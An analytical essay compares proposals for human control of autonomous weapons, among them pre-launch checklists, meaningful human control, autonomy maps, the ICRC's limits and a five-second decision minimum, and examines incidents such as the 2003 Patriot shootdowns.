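Most restrictions have to fit a particular operation, so Deveraux proposes a checklist for the staff planning a launch. He calls its items a starting point.

- **Operating limits.** The staff sets the flight paths, the areas in which the weapon may attack, and how long it may operate without human contact.
- **Targets.** The commander narrows the Pentagon's general restrictions to suit the weapon and the phase of the operation.
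- **Reasons for use.** The unit's order identifies the tactical conditions that justify an autonomous weapon, such as degraded communications, a lack of air support, or an emergency.

The last item is unusual because it requires the commander to explain why a weapon under closer control would not work. Its value depends on how strictly a unit applies it, because jamming is so common in a war like Ukraine's that "degraded communications" could justify nearly every launch.

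To specify targets, Deveraux would copy the attack guidance matrix, a table Army staffs already use to coordinate artillery and other fire support. It gives instructions by phase of the operation and type of munition. Staffs prepare it in the "decide" phase of the Army's targeting cycle, which continues with detecting targets, delivering the attack and assessing the result. According to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, brigades and divisions still rely on this cycle to coordinate their fires. For an autonomous weapon, one line of the table might permit attacks on air-defence radars anywhere in the assigned area, but only during the first night. Another might permit attacks on tanks only east of a river.

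Army staffs also set target selection standards, which determine how recent and accurate a report must be before anyone acts on it. The equivalent for a weapon that finds its own targets would be how certain its recognition software must be before it attacks. Deveraux does not propose numbers, but he thinks the required certainty should vary. It should be high for a preplanned area where civilians might be present, and lower for a position that the enemy is about to overrun, as it would be with artillery. The commander would have to set both levels before launch and define what counts as being overrun.

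Air defenders have a simpler way of setting such a standard. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an opinion essay, describes three orders that a commander can give:

- "Weapons hold" permits firing only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- "Weapons tight" permits attacks only on targets that the crew has positively identified as hostile.
- "Weapons free" permits attacks on anything the crew has not positively identified as friendly.

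According to the essay, the controlling judgment is the commander's choice among these orders, not each trigger pull, so autonomous weapons fit an existing system. That is partly true, but a soldier under "weapons tight" still has to identify each target, so the order sets a standard for the soldier's judgment without replacing it. "Weapons free" would be a very permissive setting for a machine over land, where civilian cars also haven't been identified as friendly.

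A commander must also be able to withdraw permission. In Deveraux's scenarios, operators switch the weapons off when the task is over or when friendly or neutral traffic needs to pass, and headquarters watches for weapons that behave irregularly. An air-defence crew can receive a new order by radio, but once a drone has lost its link, the commander can withdraw its permission only through a limit set before launch, such as an expiry time. A longer time limit lets the drone find more targets, but it also extends the period in which nobody can stop it.

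### A minefield in the air

Deveraux tests his framework on three imagined missions: a coordinated attack on important targets deep in enemy territory, a "bubble" of drones that protects a unit by ramming enemy aircraft, and an aerial minefield. He sets them in the future and assumes that weapons will be much better at recognising targets. The aerial minefield is the most demanding case because its weapons may operate for long periods without contact.

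In one version, loitering munitions circle over a main supply route that enemy forces must use to move fuel and ammunition. The four pillars would apply as follows.

| Pillar | What the headquarters must do |
|---|---|
| Certification | Include certified operators in the planning, and have them monitor the weapons when distance, communications and staffing allow |
| Authority | Publish an order that clearly authorises the minefield |
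| Restrictions | Set the boundaries, a time window that fits friendly attacks, and the rule for recognising a target |
| Accountability | Keep track of every weapon, look for strikes that nobody saw, and tell unused weapons to report back, return to base or fly to a self-destruct area |

The target rule is the weakest part of the plan. Deveraux suggests letting the munitions attack when they find three or more vehicles together or identify a bulk fuel system. An aid convoy or three families fleeing a town in three cars would meet the first condition, and a tanker bringing fuel to a hospital could meet the second.

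The rule is also hard to reconcile with his own proposed restriction on wheeled vehicles that a weapon could mistake for civilian ones, since supply trucks are mostly wheeled. He describes another version of the minefield in which the weapons attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. That version follows his restrictions much better, but it would let the fuel trucks through. To justify the convoy rule, a commander would need good evidence that civilians do not use the road, and that evidence becomes less reliable every hour the weapons stay up. The mission against deep targets has a similar problem, because its weapons might look for tents with heavy radio emissions, which could be field hospitals as well as command posts.

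Accountability is also harder to establish than it appears from the table. Deveraux acknowledges that the munitions could attack without anyone knowing, and proposes sending surveillance aircraft to check afterwards. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. Unless it has already transmitted its sensor data, investigators would have the order, the software and some wreckage, but no record of how the weapon classified its target.

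In the drone bubble, an operator would normally supervise the drones on a tablet. If the unit came under attack or was about to be overrun, the commander could lift that duty so the operator could join the fight on the ground. As Deveraux points out, losing a drone to another drone matters far less than losing a life, so relaxed supervision is easier to defend here. Even so, he wants planners to identify beforehand which conditions justify the change, and he warns that the drones may struggle to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

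### What earlier weapons show

Deveraux argues that the US military has long let machines make part of the decision to attack, and gives mines, missile defences and weapons that hunt for important targets as historical examples.

Sense and Destroy Armor, an artillery shell that US forces fired during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has the best combat record of the hunting weapons. Each shell released two submunitions that descended by parachute, scanned the ground with infrared and radar sensors, and fired at any vehicle they found. The submunitions destroyed nearly 50 enemy vehicles. However, Deveraux classes the shell as semi-autonomous, and each submunition scanned a circle only about 150 metres across. A search area of ten kilometres by ten would be more than 5,000 times as large.

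Weapons with more freedom have been used less. The Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s could fly to an area beyond the horizon and search for an enemy ship by radar. Scharre calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon, but the Navy never used it against an enemy. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was meant to search a wide area for mobile ground targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, leaders considered the risk of unintended engagements too high, especially over larger search areas or longer missions.

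This last case is evidence against Deveraux's conclusion. The weapon worked in testing and a commander could have set its limits, but officials still did not trust it to operate over a large area for a long time. Deveraux replies that AI and mass-produced drones have reversed the old balance of cost and benefit. With cheap drones, a commander no longer wastes an expensive missile searching an empty area, and better recognition software may reduce mistakes. But the low price also lets a force launch hundreds of weapons, each of which can make a mistake.

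Missile defence is the strongest precedent for accepting autonomy, and Deveraux acknowledges its failings. States accept that Patriot and Aegis can fire without human approval in some modes, even though air-defence incidents have killed friendly forces and civilians, including those aboard an Iranian airliner that US forces shot down in 1988. Deveraux doubts that supervision of these systems is as meaningful as people suppose, because operators have little time to intervene and tend to trust the machine too readily (automation bias). He concludes that the most important decisions are where to place the system, what limits to set and when to switch it on.

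He may be right, but missile defences operate under different conditions from a drone deep in enemy territory. They guard a known place and mostly fire at objects in the air, and their crews can switch them off after a first mistake. That people will accept decisions made in advance under those conditions doesn't show that they should accept them for a weapon that roams over roads and cannot receive an order to stop.

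Mines come closest to a weapon without a link. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War sat on the seabed, listened for submarines while ignoring surface ships, and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Once laid and activated, it could choose and attack a target with no further human involvement. Because civilians rarely travel by submarine, its designers could avoid harming them more easily than the planners of an aerial minefield could.

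Land mines are a counterexample. Somebody decides where to lay them and how much weight sets them off, so they meet Deveraux's description of human input before the attack. He concedes that their victims are not always enemies, or even soldiers. Most countries have joined a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, largely because of the civilians they kill and maim. Those governments decided that judgment before activation was not enough. The history therefore supports relying on advance judgment more strongly for distinctive targets in places with few civilians than for autonomous weapons in general.

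### DiNapoli's case for meaningful human control

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army major and lawyer, agrees that the military should stop talking about the loop. But he wants the Pentagon to adopt "meaningful human control," a phrase American diplomats have resisted for years, as its standard for AI in targeting. He considers human control of a system generally meaningful if a person can understand and shape its outcomes.

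DiNapoli compares four earlier definitions of human control, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, the British group Article 36, the International Committee of the Red Cross, and the Center for a New American Security. The first three require that a person be able to intervene, which would rule out a weapon whose communications link has failed. DiNapoli rejects that requirement as too narrow and contrary to what states already do. He thinks people can exercise control by designing and testing a weapon, by operating it, or by supervising it, and that less control in one of these ways requires more in another.

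He compares this to a father walking through a park with his own child and a neighbour's. The father has taught his own child to stop at the road, so a spoken reminder is enough. He knows less about the neighbour's child and may have to hold their hand. By the same logic, a weapon that will fly without a link needs more testing and tighter limits than one an operator can watch.

DiNapoli does not explain how much testing makes up for a given loss of supervision. Testing may also replace supervision only up to a point, because engineers can use it to learn how a weapon behaves, but it cannot be used to predict who will be on a road tomorrow. DiNapoli reports that the Red Cross is similarly unsure whether control during development and deployment can compensate for little or no control while the weapon is selecting and attacking targets.

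DiNapoli's hardest example for Deveraux is an autonomous Reaper, a large armed drone, that follows enemy fighters through a crowded city towards a known command post. The drone waits until they turn into a quieter street and then fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. One block later, the fighters would have reached a clearing with no civilians. DiNapoli thinks the strike might be lawful, since the civilian deaths may not have been excessive for the military advantage and the drone waited for a less crowded spot. But he asks whether a person would have held fire a little longer. He thinks a human has to be involved so that someone on one side of a war recognises the humanity of the people on the other.

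The best reply from Deveraux's side is that the commander wrote a bad order. The order could have told the drone to wait for the clearing, or to fire only if its sensors found no civilians nearby. The commander knew where the command post was, so he or she could have foreseen the problem. A tired human operator might also have fired early. DiNapoli's example also calls for more human involvement than his own definition requires. The definition does not clearly rule out the strike, since people who had designed, tested and directed the drone well could be said to understand and shape its outcomes.

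DiNapoli's side can answer that planners will foresee some clearings and miss others. Unlike a drone following an order, a person watching the street can show mercy for a reason nobody wrote down. His test also catches a failure that Deveraux's might miss, in which a certified staff completes every item on the checklist for a weapon whose behaviour in that city nobody really understands. Deveraux would count the planning as sufficient judgment, but DiNapoli would still ask whether anyone could predict and shape what the weapon did. Deveraux's checklist is easier to follow under pressure, so a sensible policy might use it, with DiNapoli's question as the test of whether the staff has completed it properly.

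They hold similar views on responsibility, though DiNapoli traces it further back. In his example, a commander sends a drone after a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat, and it kills a civilian. If many men in the area fitted that description, the commander and the intelligence staff are mainly at fault. If the software mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, designers and testers may be responsible. If the drone could never tell the two colours apart and nobody had told the commander, those who trained its operators may be at fault.

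Deveraux also shows how easily an investigation can stop at the last person involved. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Nobody who developed or installed that system is known to have faced consequences. A commander who accepts responsibility for an autonomous weapon under Deveraux's rules could end up in the captain's position, so there is good reason to include technical experts on the investigating team, as he proposes.

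DiNapoli and Deveraux both want the Pentagon to be more specific than the US government has been abroad. At the Geneva session that ended on 6 March 2026, several states sought binding language on "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. US representatives would not accept fixed thresholds that could constrain military operations, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. DiNapoli thinks American practice already amounts to meaningful human control, and that the United States could help define the phrase by accepting it. Deveraux takes no side on the wording, but the requirements he wants commanders to meet before launch would be thresholds, at least in domestic policy.

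### Draft procedures for a 90-second decision

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, describes the problem as a single officer faces it. At 02:47 a partner country's AI recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The target is one of seven on a list, and analysts the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying it. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. There is no set procedure, so the officer has to ask whether the partner's standard or Australia's applies.

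The writer, who claims experience of such decisions, says that published Australian doctrine does not yet answer this. While it is being written, units could draft procedures of their own, and the article offers five examples:

- **Call and response.** The operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model that produced it and where the data came from. The commander repeats each element before authorising the strike.
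- **Bias flag.** Staff mark a recommendation if the training data is of unknown origin or came from a partner, or if engineers have recently updated the model. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes the records that staff must keep and what triggers a later review.
- **Second pair of eyes.** A second officer must agree if the expected harm to civilians passes a set level, or if the recommendation comes from a partner.
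- **Legal script.** The legal officer asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike.
- **Review after the strike.** The unit records the model, its confidence, the evidence and any flags, and passes the record up so that it can inform doctrine.

These procedures cover strikes that software recommends and a commander approves, so they would not control a weapon that finds its own targets after launch, but some would be easy to adapt. Before launching a loitering munition, an operator could read out its area, expiry time, permitted targets and software version, and the commander could repeat them. A second officer could check any mission that would run without contact for longer than a set time.

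In the call and response, the commander would also say the confidence score aloud, which is useful only if somebody has checked how often recommendations with that score are wrong. A score of 0.94 should mean that about six in every hundred are wrong. If all seven targets on the list had that score, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 35 percent.

The article also warns that a machine's recommendations can distort the judgment of the person who approves them. It cites reports that Israeli personnel approved recommendations from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, after about 20 seconds. The Israeli military disputes that account and says its systems support human analysis without replacing it. The legal script might slow such approvals, but five questions in 30 seconds leave six seconds for each. The article presents the procedures as drafts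 for units to try on their next exercise and reminds commanders that they can also refuse the strike.

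## How location and type of target change what is allowed

The same limits may suit one part of a flight but not another. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, imagines an attack drone that crosses an inhabited village, a friendly platoon's position and an empty stretch of enemy territory in one flight. A setting strict enough for the village would leave most of the drone's autonomy unused over the empty ground. Carey would therefore use a map to vary the threshold by location. Ray Ramos, a former Ranger platoon leader, would vary it by kind of battlefield, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would vary it mainly by type of target.

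### A map loaded before launch

Carey thinks the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack is "effectively dead". Approval takes a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and he argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Approval can still work with fibre-optic drones and in places with little jamming. Elsewhere, he says, an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is not exercising judgment.

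He wants commanders to make two decisions earlier, while they have time to think. They would choose the drone's program, meaning the classes of target it may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. They would also give it a map that limits the program by place and time:

- Each drone has a certified rating, which reflects how confident the force is that it can carry out each program.
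- The commander classifies the risk in every part, or cell, of the operating area.
- The commander sets an autonomy ceiling for each cell, which is the most freedom a weapon may have there, and a time window in which it applies.
- The drone carries the map and changes programs by itself when it crosses a line or reaches a set time.

In Carey's account, a suitably rated drone may attack a defined class of target by itself during a permitted time window if the cell contains no civilians or friendly troops. The limits are stricter in a cell containing a hospital. A drone with a high enough rating may still choose targets there by itself, but others need direct human control, so they could not attack if their link failed. Surprisingly, a rating could be enough to let a drone attack by itself near a hospital. Carey does not say how high the rating would have to be or who would issue it, and the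 hospital's safety would depend on both.

Armed forces already control fire by place and time. A kill box, for instance, is a marked area that a commander opens to attack for a set period. Carey would add a level of autonomy to such measures. He says staffs already produce the intelligence the map would need, but admits that "the real work" is keeping it correct as the battle moves.

Reviewing the cells could be a lot of work. An area ten kilometres by ten contains 400 cells that are 500 metres across, so an officer who reviewed them all every hour would have nine seconds for each. Cells two kilometres across would reduce the number to 25 and allow more than two minutes for each, but one cell might then contain both a tank company and a clinic. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells in real time and would welcome maps drafted by software, as long as a person makes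 the final decision. He thinks people can choose a cell size that allows deliberate review. If the cells are too small, the officer will approve the machine's map as hastily as the operator approved its targets.

### Why a warship is a poor model for drones

Carey's idea of choosing a program comes from Aegis warships. Their commanders select among preset "doctrines", which give the system more freedom against some threats than others, instead of approving every interception.

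He thinks this alone would not work for drones. A warship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people for each machine, so its commander has time to pick a program. A swarm of attack drones might need a different program from block to block and hour to hour, and nobody could keep changing each drone's settings. Changing them in flight also requires a working link, and the lack of one is a main reason for using autonomous drones. The Pentagon makes a similar distinction by exempting supervised defence against equipment, but not autonomous attack, from senior review.

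A drone can follow a map without a communications link by using an onboard clock and inertial navigation, which estimates position from the drone's own movements. Inertial estimates drift. If the error grew by 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone could be 200 metres off after 20 kilometres, which might put it over a village instead of the field next to it. Carey would not certify a drone to act alone in a map cell where its error could exceed the limit for that cell. Planners could also leave a buffer around the village.

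The map would record each boundary's author, rating, timestamp and expiry, so investigators could also use it to check whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the drone's certification was justified.

But a marked area protects nobody inside it unless the order also restricts the targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone maker on a test near Bakhmut: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Carey's defined target classes should prevent an order that broad, but he does not restrict which classes a commander may choose, so enemy soldiers could be one.

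### Ramos's case against autonomy in close combat

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where sensors find few things that resemble a target. He wants a person to make the lethal decision in close ground combat, where a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Software can compare the image with patterns it has learned, but Ramos does not believe that more data or computing power will let it judge what the child is doing.

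Ramos draws on his own mistake. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

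This incident is an odd choice of evidence for human judgment. Trained people watched, reported, confirmed and decided, and they still shot at the wrong place. An autonomous weapon acting on the same reports would probably have made the same mistake, but one with better sensors might not have. Ramos partly accepts this, writing that the outcome might have been different if AI had combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions. That supports using AI to advise the platoon leader, but leaves open whether AI should ever make the decision itself.

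The incident shows that several sources can agree and still be wrong. Agreement is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Snipers who have heard that the enemy is closing in are more likely to mistake any movement for the enemy, and software that gives weight to the same intercepts could make a similar error. A hundred drones running that software could all repeat it. Ramos learned of his mistake from a panicked radio call, which a weapon without a communications link could not have received. These risks are better reasons for caution than a general claim that people judge well.

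Legal scholars have had a similar argument. Heller (2023) contends that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons assumes an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. The soldier in Ramos's own account was exhausted and misinformed. In a reply, Bo (2025) objects to pitting humans against machines and rejects the prediction that autonomous weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy. Her objection matters here because we cannot infer from human error in Khowst how often a particular weapon would err in the same mountains, which we could learn only from tests in similar conditions.

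The environments Ramos considers easier also have problems. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The Navy blamed a lack of joint training, forceful backup on the cruiser and cohesion across the carrier group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data network connecting the ships and jets had "noticeably degraded" in the preceding weeks and suffered regular outages. On 2 March 2026, during the US war against Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es over Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that all six aviators survived and that investigators were looking into the incident.

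Investigators did not blame autonomy for the Gettysburg incident, and a person may well have made the mistake over Kuwait too, so neither case shows that a machine would do worse in the air. But even a clear sensor view of an aircraft may not reveal whose side it is on. Ramos's distinction between the sky and the street reflects how hard it is to recognise an object, which is only part of deciding whether to attack it.

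### The Red Cross line between people and objects

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) sets out the organisation's position in detail. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that people design or use to attack humans directly. It would also ban those whose workings and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Every other autonomous weapon would face a combination of limits:

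- **Target.** The weapon may attack only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, radars, missiles and warships.
- **Area and duration.** The user must limit where and for how long the weapon operates.
- **Scale.** The user must limit how much force the weapon applies, including the number of engagements.
- **Situation.** The user may activate the weapon only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
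- **Supervision.** A person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off, as far as this is feasible. If it is not, the weapon needs an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself.

The ICRC gives no figures for these limits. It says they build on current practice, in which armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against objects, mostly away from civilians and nearly always under real-time supervision. It treats mines as an exception.

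A tank is a military object "by nature" wherever it goes, but some objects are lawful targets only for a time. A hotel may be a target while troops are staying in it, and a bus while it carries soldiers to the front. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, such as a shape or a radar signature. The commander does not know which object that will be, and so has to judge every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if the legal status of the targets is unlikely to change between activation and the strike.

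A person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers are protected once they are surrendering, or are defenceless because they are wounded or unconscious. There is no agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France, among others, regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. Sensors may also detect little difference between a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to raise it. The ICRC warns that a swarm of autonomous weapons unable to recognise such signs could leave no survivors, which may violate the ban on denying quarter.

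Planners can mark on Carey's map where civilians live, but they cannot mark where soldiers will be wounded or surrender, which may happen anywhere there is fighting, including in a cell with no civilians. To protect these soldiers, a commander would have to restrict what the weapon may target as well as where.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines is a precedent for this distinction, because it leaves anti-vehicle mines legal. The distinction is imperfect, since a weapon that destroys a tank usually kills the crew, and crew members who want to surrender may have no way of showing it from inside. The rule at least protects those who climb out and walk away, because the weapon targets only tanks. A weapon that recognises only the model of a tank also cannot tell friend from enemy, so it could attack its own side in a war like the one between Russia and Ukraine, which both use the Soviet-designed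 T-72.

Aiming at objects does not protect the people nearby either. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 in which drones trained to hit fuel canisters killed three civilians. The ICRC's limits would have ruled out that strike both because fuel canisters near a petrol station are not military by nature and because civilians were present.

The ICRC's rules would considerably limit what a military could do. A unit facing an infantry assault could not send autonomous drones against the soldiers, even in a field with no civilians and with every communications link jammed. It also could not send them after utility trucks that enemy soldiers had taken over, because the ICRC sees a high risk that similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians would trigger a strike. Deveraux's optional short list of air-defence systems and tracked vehicles is close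 to the ICRC's position, but his aerial minefield for convoys is not.

The ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects. Image-recognition software commonly relies on machine learning, so a strict reading of the ban on unpredictable weapons might prohibit many weapons even if they were limited to attacking tanks. The ICRC's reasoning is strongest for software that keeps changing after activation. If the software stays fixed, a force could at least measure how it behaves in tests, as Carey's certification would require, but testers would still have to show that the results hold in battle.

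None of this is binding yet. In August 2026 governments were discussing a draft text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed the draft as a basis for negotiations but objected that it did not ban targeting people and that negotiators had removed a clause limiting targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC proposed restoring that clause and prohibiting any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person.

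In a joint appeal that month, UN Secretary-General Guterres and ICRC President Spoljaric called the autonomous targeting of humans a "moral red line". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the November conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

### Boundaries, old maps and civilians who arrive

The proposals are easiest to compare when something goes wrong after launch. The column for Ramos gives what his argument implies.

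| Event | Carey | ICRC | Ramos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weapon crosses a boundary | It changes to the program for the new cell, or falls back to its most restrictive mode | It should operate only within a limited area, and someone should be able to switch it off | If it enters close ground combat, a person must make the lethal decision |
| The map is out of date | The drone follows the old map until the time window closes | The commander must have allowed for foreseeable changes, and must keep checking where feasible | On the ground, a person must judge the scene as it is now |
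| Civilians enter a permitted zone | The commander can reclassify the cell, but needs a link to tell the drone | The user must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an unlawful attack | On the ground, a person must decide whether to fire |

Carey's rule for boundaries is ambiguous. He wants a drone to change programs by itself as it moves between cells, but he also says that after crossing a boundary it should stay in its most restrictive mode until someone loads a "fresh designation". Taken literally, the second rule would stop a jammed drone from attacking anywhere beyond its first cell. He probably means that the drone may use any valid designation already on its map and should switch to the most restrictive mode only where there is none. A force would have to settle this before writing the software.

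With an old map, the length of the time window matters as much as the position of the lines. In half an hour a family on foot can walk about 2.5 kilometres, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can travel 25. A cell that was empty when the commander checked it could therefore soon contain people who had been well outside it. Windows near a road would have to be short, perhaps only minutes, unless the commander had good reason to think no civilians could reach the cell. The ICRC is stricter about the launch itself, and would regard activating the weapon as an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger strikes, even if none came.

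Carey and the ICRC disagree most about civilians whom nobody expected. Carey treats the commander's decision about the cell as the judgment the law requires. The ICRC says that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues after launch. Carey could answer that this duty covers only what is feasible, and that nobody can recall a drone without a link. But the ICRC holds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. On that view, a commander with a fibre-optic drone in range of the target might have to use it instead of one that nobody can recall.

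## What an operator needs in order to supervise while the link works

An operator who can recall a drone still has to notice that something is wrong, and notice it soon enough. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with robotics and AI experts, gives three conditions for supervising an autonomous machine:

- continuous awareness of the situation
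- enough time to override the machine, switch it off or take back control
- a means of doing so, either physical controls or, for a remote machine, a permanent communication link

A working link provides the means, but it cannot make the operator understand what is on the screen, and any delay uses up time.

The ICRC doesn't think these conditions are enough. Operators may trust the machine too much (automation bias), or not know what state it is in when they step in. They may also feel that responsibility has passed to the machine (the "moral buffer"). Intervening also has risks. An operator who breaks off a drone's attack still has an armed drone in the air and needs somewhere safe to send it.

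### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people, with operators at the controls both times.

On 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes how little the crew knew:

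- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, so a descending jet could match them.
- The Tornado's identification system did not answer the battery's signal, probably because of a power failure that the aircrew did not know about.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to use a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and saw little of the wider airspace.
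- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would take a second look before a battery fired. But on 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor apparently found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing its pilot. The officer's link worked well enough to carry his order, but according to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, he either did not know which mode the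 batteries were in or forgot.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, took part in the Army's review of the shootdowns of friendly aircraft. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war, or 18 percent, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 allied flights and only nine engagements of real ballistic missiles. If the software had wrongly flagged just one flight in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would have been false. A crew trained to trust the software would have had little reason to suspect that so many were false.

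The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, supported by new software, displays and training.

Hawley is less hopeful about operators. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very poor at this, and that a badly trained crew leaves the system fully automatic in practice. He had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley found that the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved operators on before they became proficient. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported in fiscal year 2015 that training was still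 inadequate for complex engagements. Even so, Hawley supports heavy automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who supervise too closely could slow the defence.

### A five-second minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants the law to guarantee operators some time to think. In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik starts from a standard account of situational awareness, which has three levels:

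1. Perception: noticing what is there.
2. Comprehension: working out what it means.
3. Projection: anticipating what will happen next.

For the Patriot crew, perception meant seeing a symbol on the radar screen and noticing that there was no identification reply. Comprehension would have meant realising that a friendly jet with a broken transponder could look the same. Projection would have meant expecting such a jet to turn towards its base. Each level depends on the one below it, and all three take time.

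Viteznik proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation of a lethal attack and the attack itself. Her main evidence comes from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness. Their awareness continued to improve meaningfully up to about seven seconds, but improved little after that. For an upper limit, she cites research on combat identification, which found that identification became significantly worse when position updates were delayed by about ten seconds.

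This is fairly weak support for the number five. A driver who looks up sees a road, which he has years of practice reading, while a weapon operator may see only a symbol and a score. The research on position updates is about old information, so it does not show that spending ten seconds studying fresh information would do harm. ARI also says the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado case, but according to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute, 12 times the proposed minimum, and still fired.

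ARI would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets and shells, because they have no time to wait. Commanders could waive the minimum delay for operational need, and those under the most pressure would probably do so most often. ARI acknowledges that an enemy without such a delay could act faster. The proposal's great advantage over a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment" is that engineers can build a five-second delay into a weapon and inspectors can check that it works. The services could require more time where civilians are nearby or the target is hard to identify.

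### When a veto exists only on paper

Whether five seconds is enough also depends on when the five seconds start. An operator-supervised drone might alert its operator before it attacks and go ahead unless the operator stops it. The time to spare is then the time from alert to impact, minus the link delay and the time the operator needs to understand and decide. The numbers below are invented.

| Seconds | Good link | Slow link | Good link, second of two simultaneous alerts |
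|---|---|---|---|
| From alert to impact | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Link delay, both ways | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Time to understand and decide | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Time to spare | 3 | −1 | −4 |

With a good link and a single alert, the operator can stop the attack with three seconds to spare. With a slow link, the order to stop arrives a second after impact. Even with a good link, an operator who receives two alerts at once deals with the first in time but reaches the second too late.

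All three cases would meet a five-second minimum measured from alert to impact. A stricter rule would count only the time between the picture appearing on the operator's screen and the last moment an order to break off could still work. It would also require enough time for each target separately, because five seconds shared among ten alerts is half a second each.

A veto is nominal if the operator cannot use it in time under the conditions the force expects in battle, even if it works on a test range. It is also close to nominal if the screen shows only the software's conclusion, since the operator then has no grounds for disagreeing.

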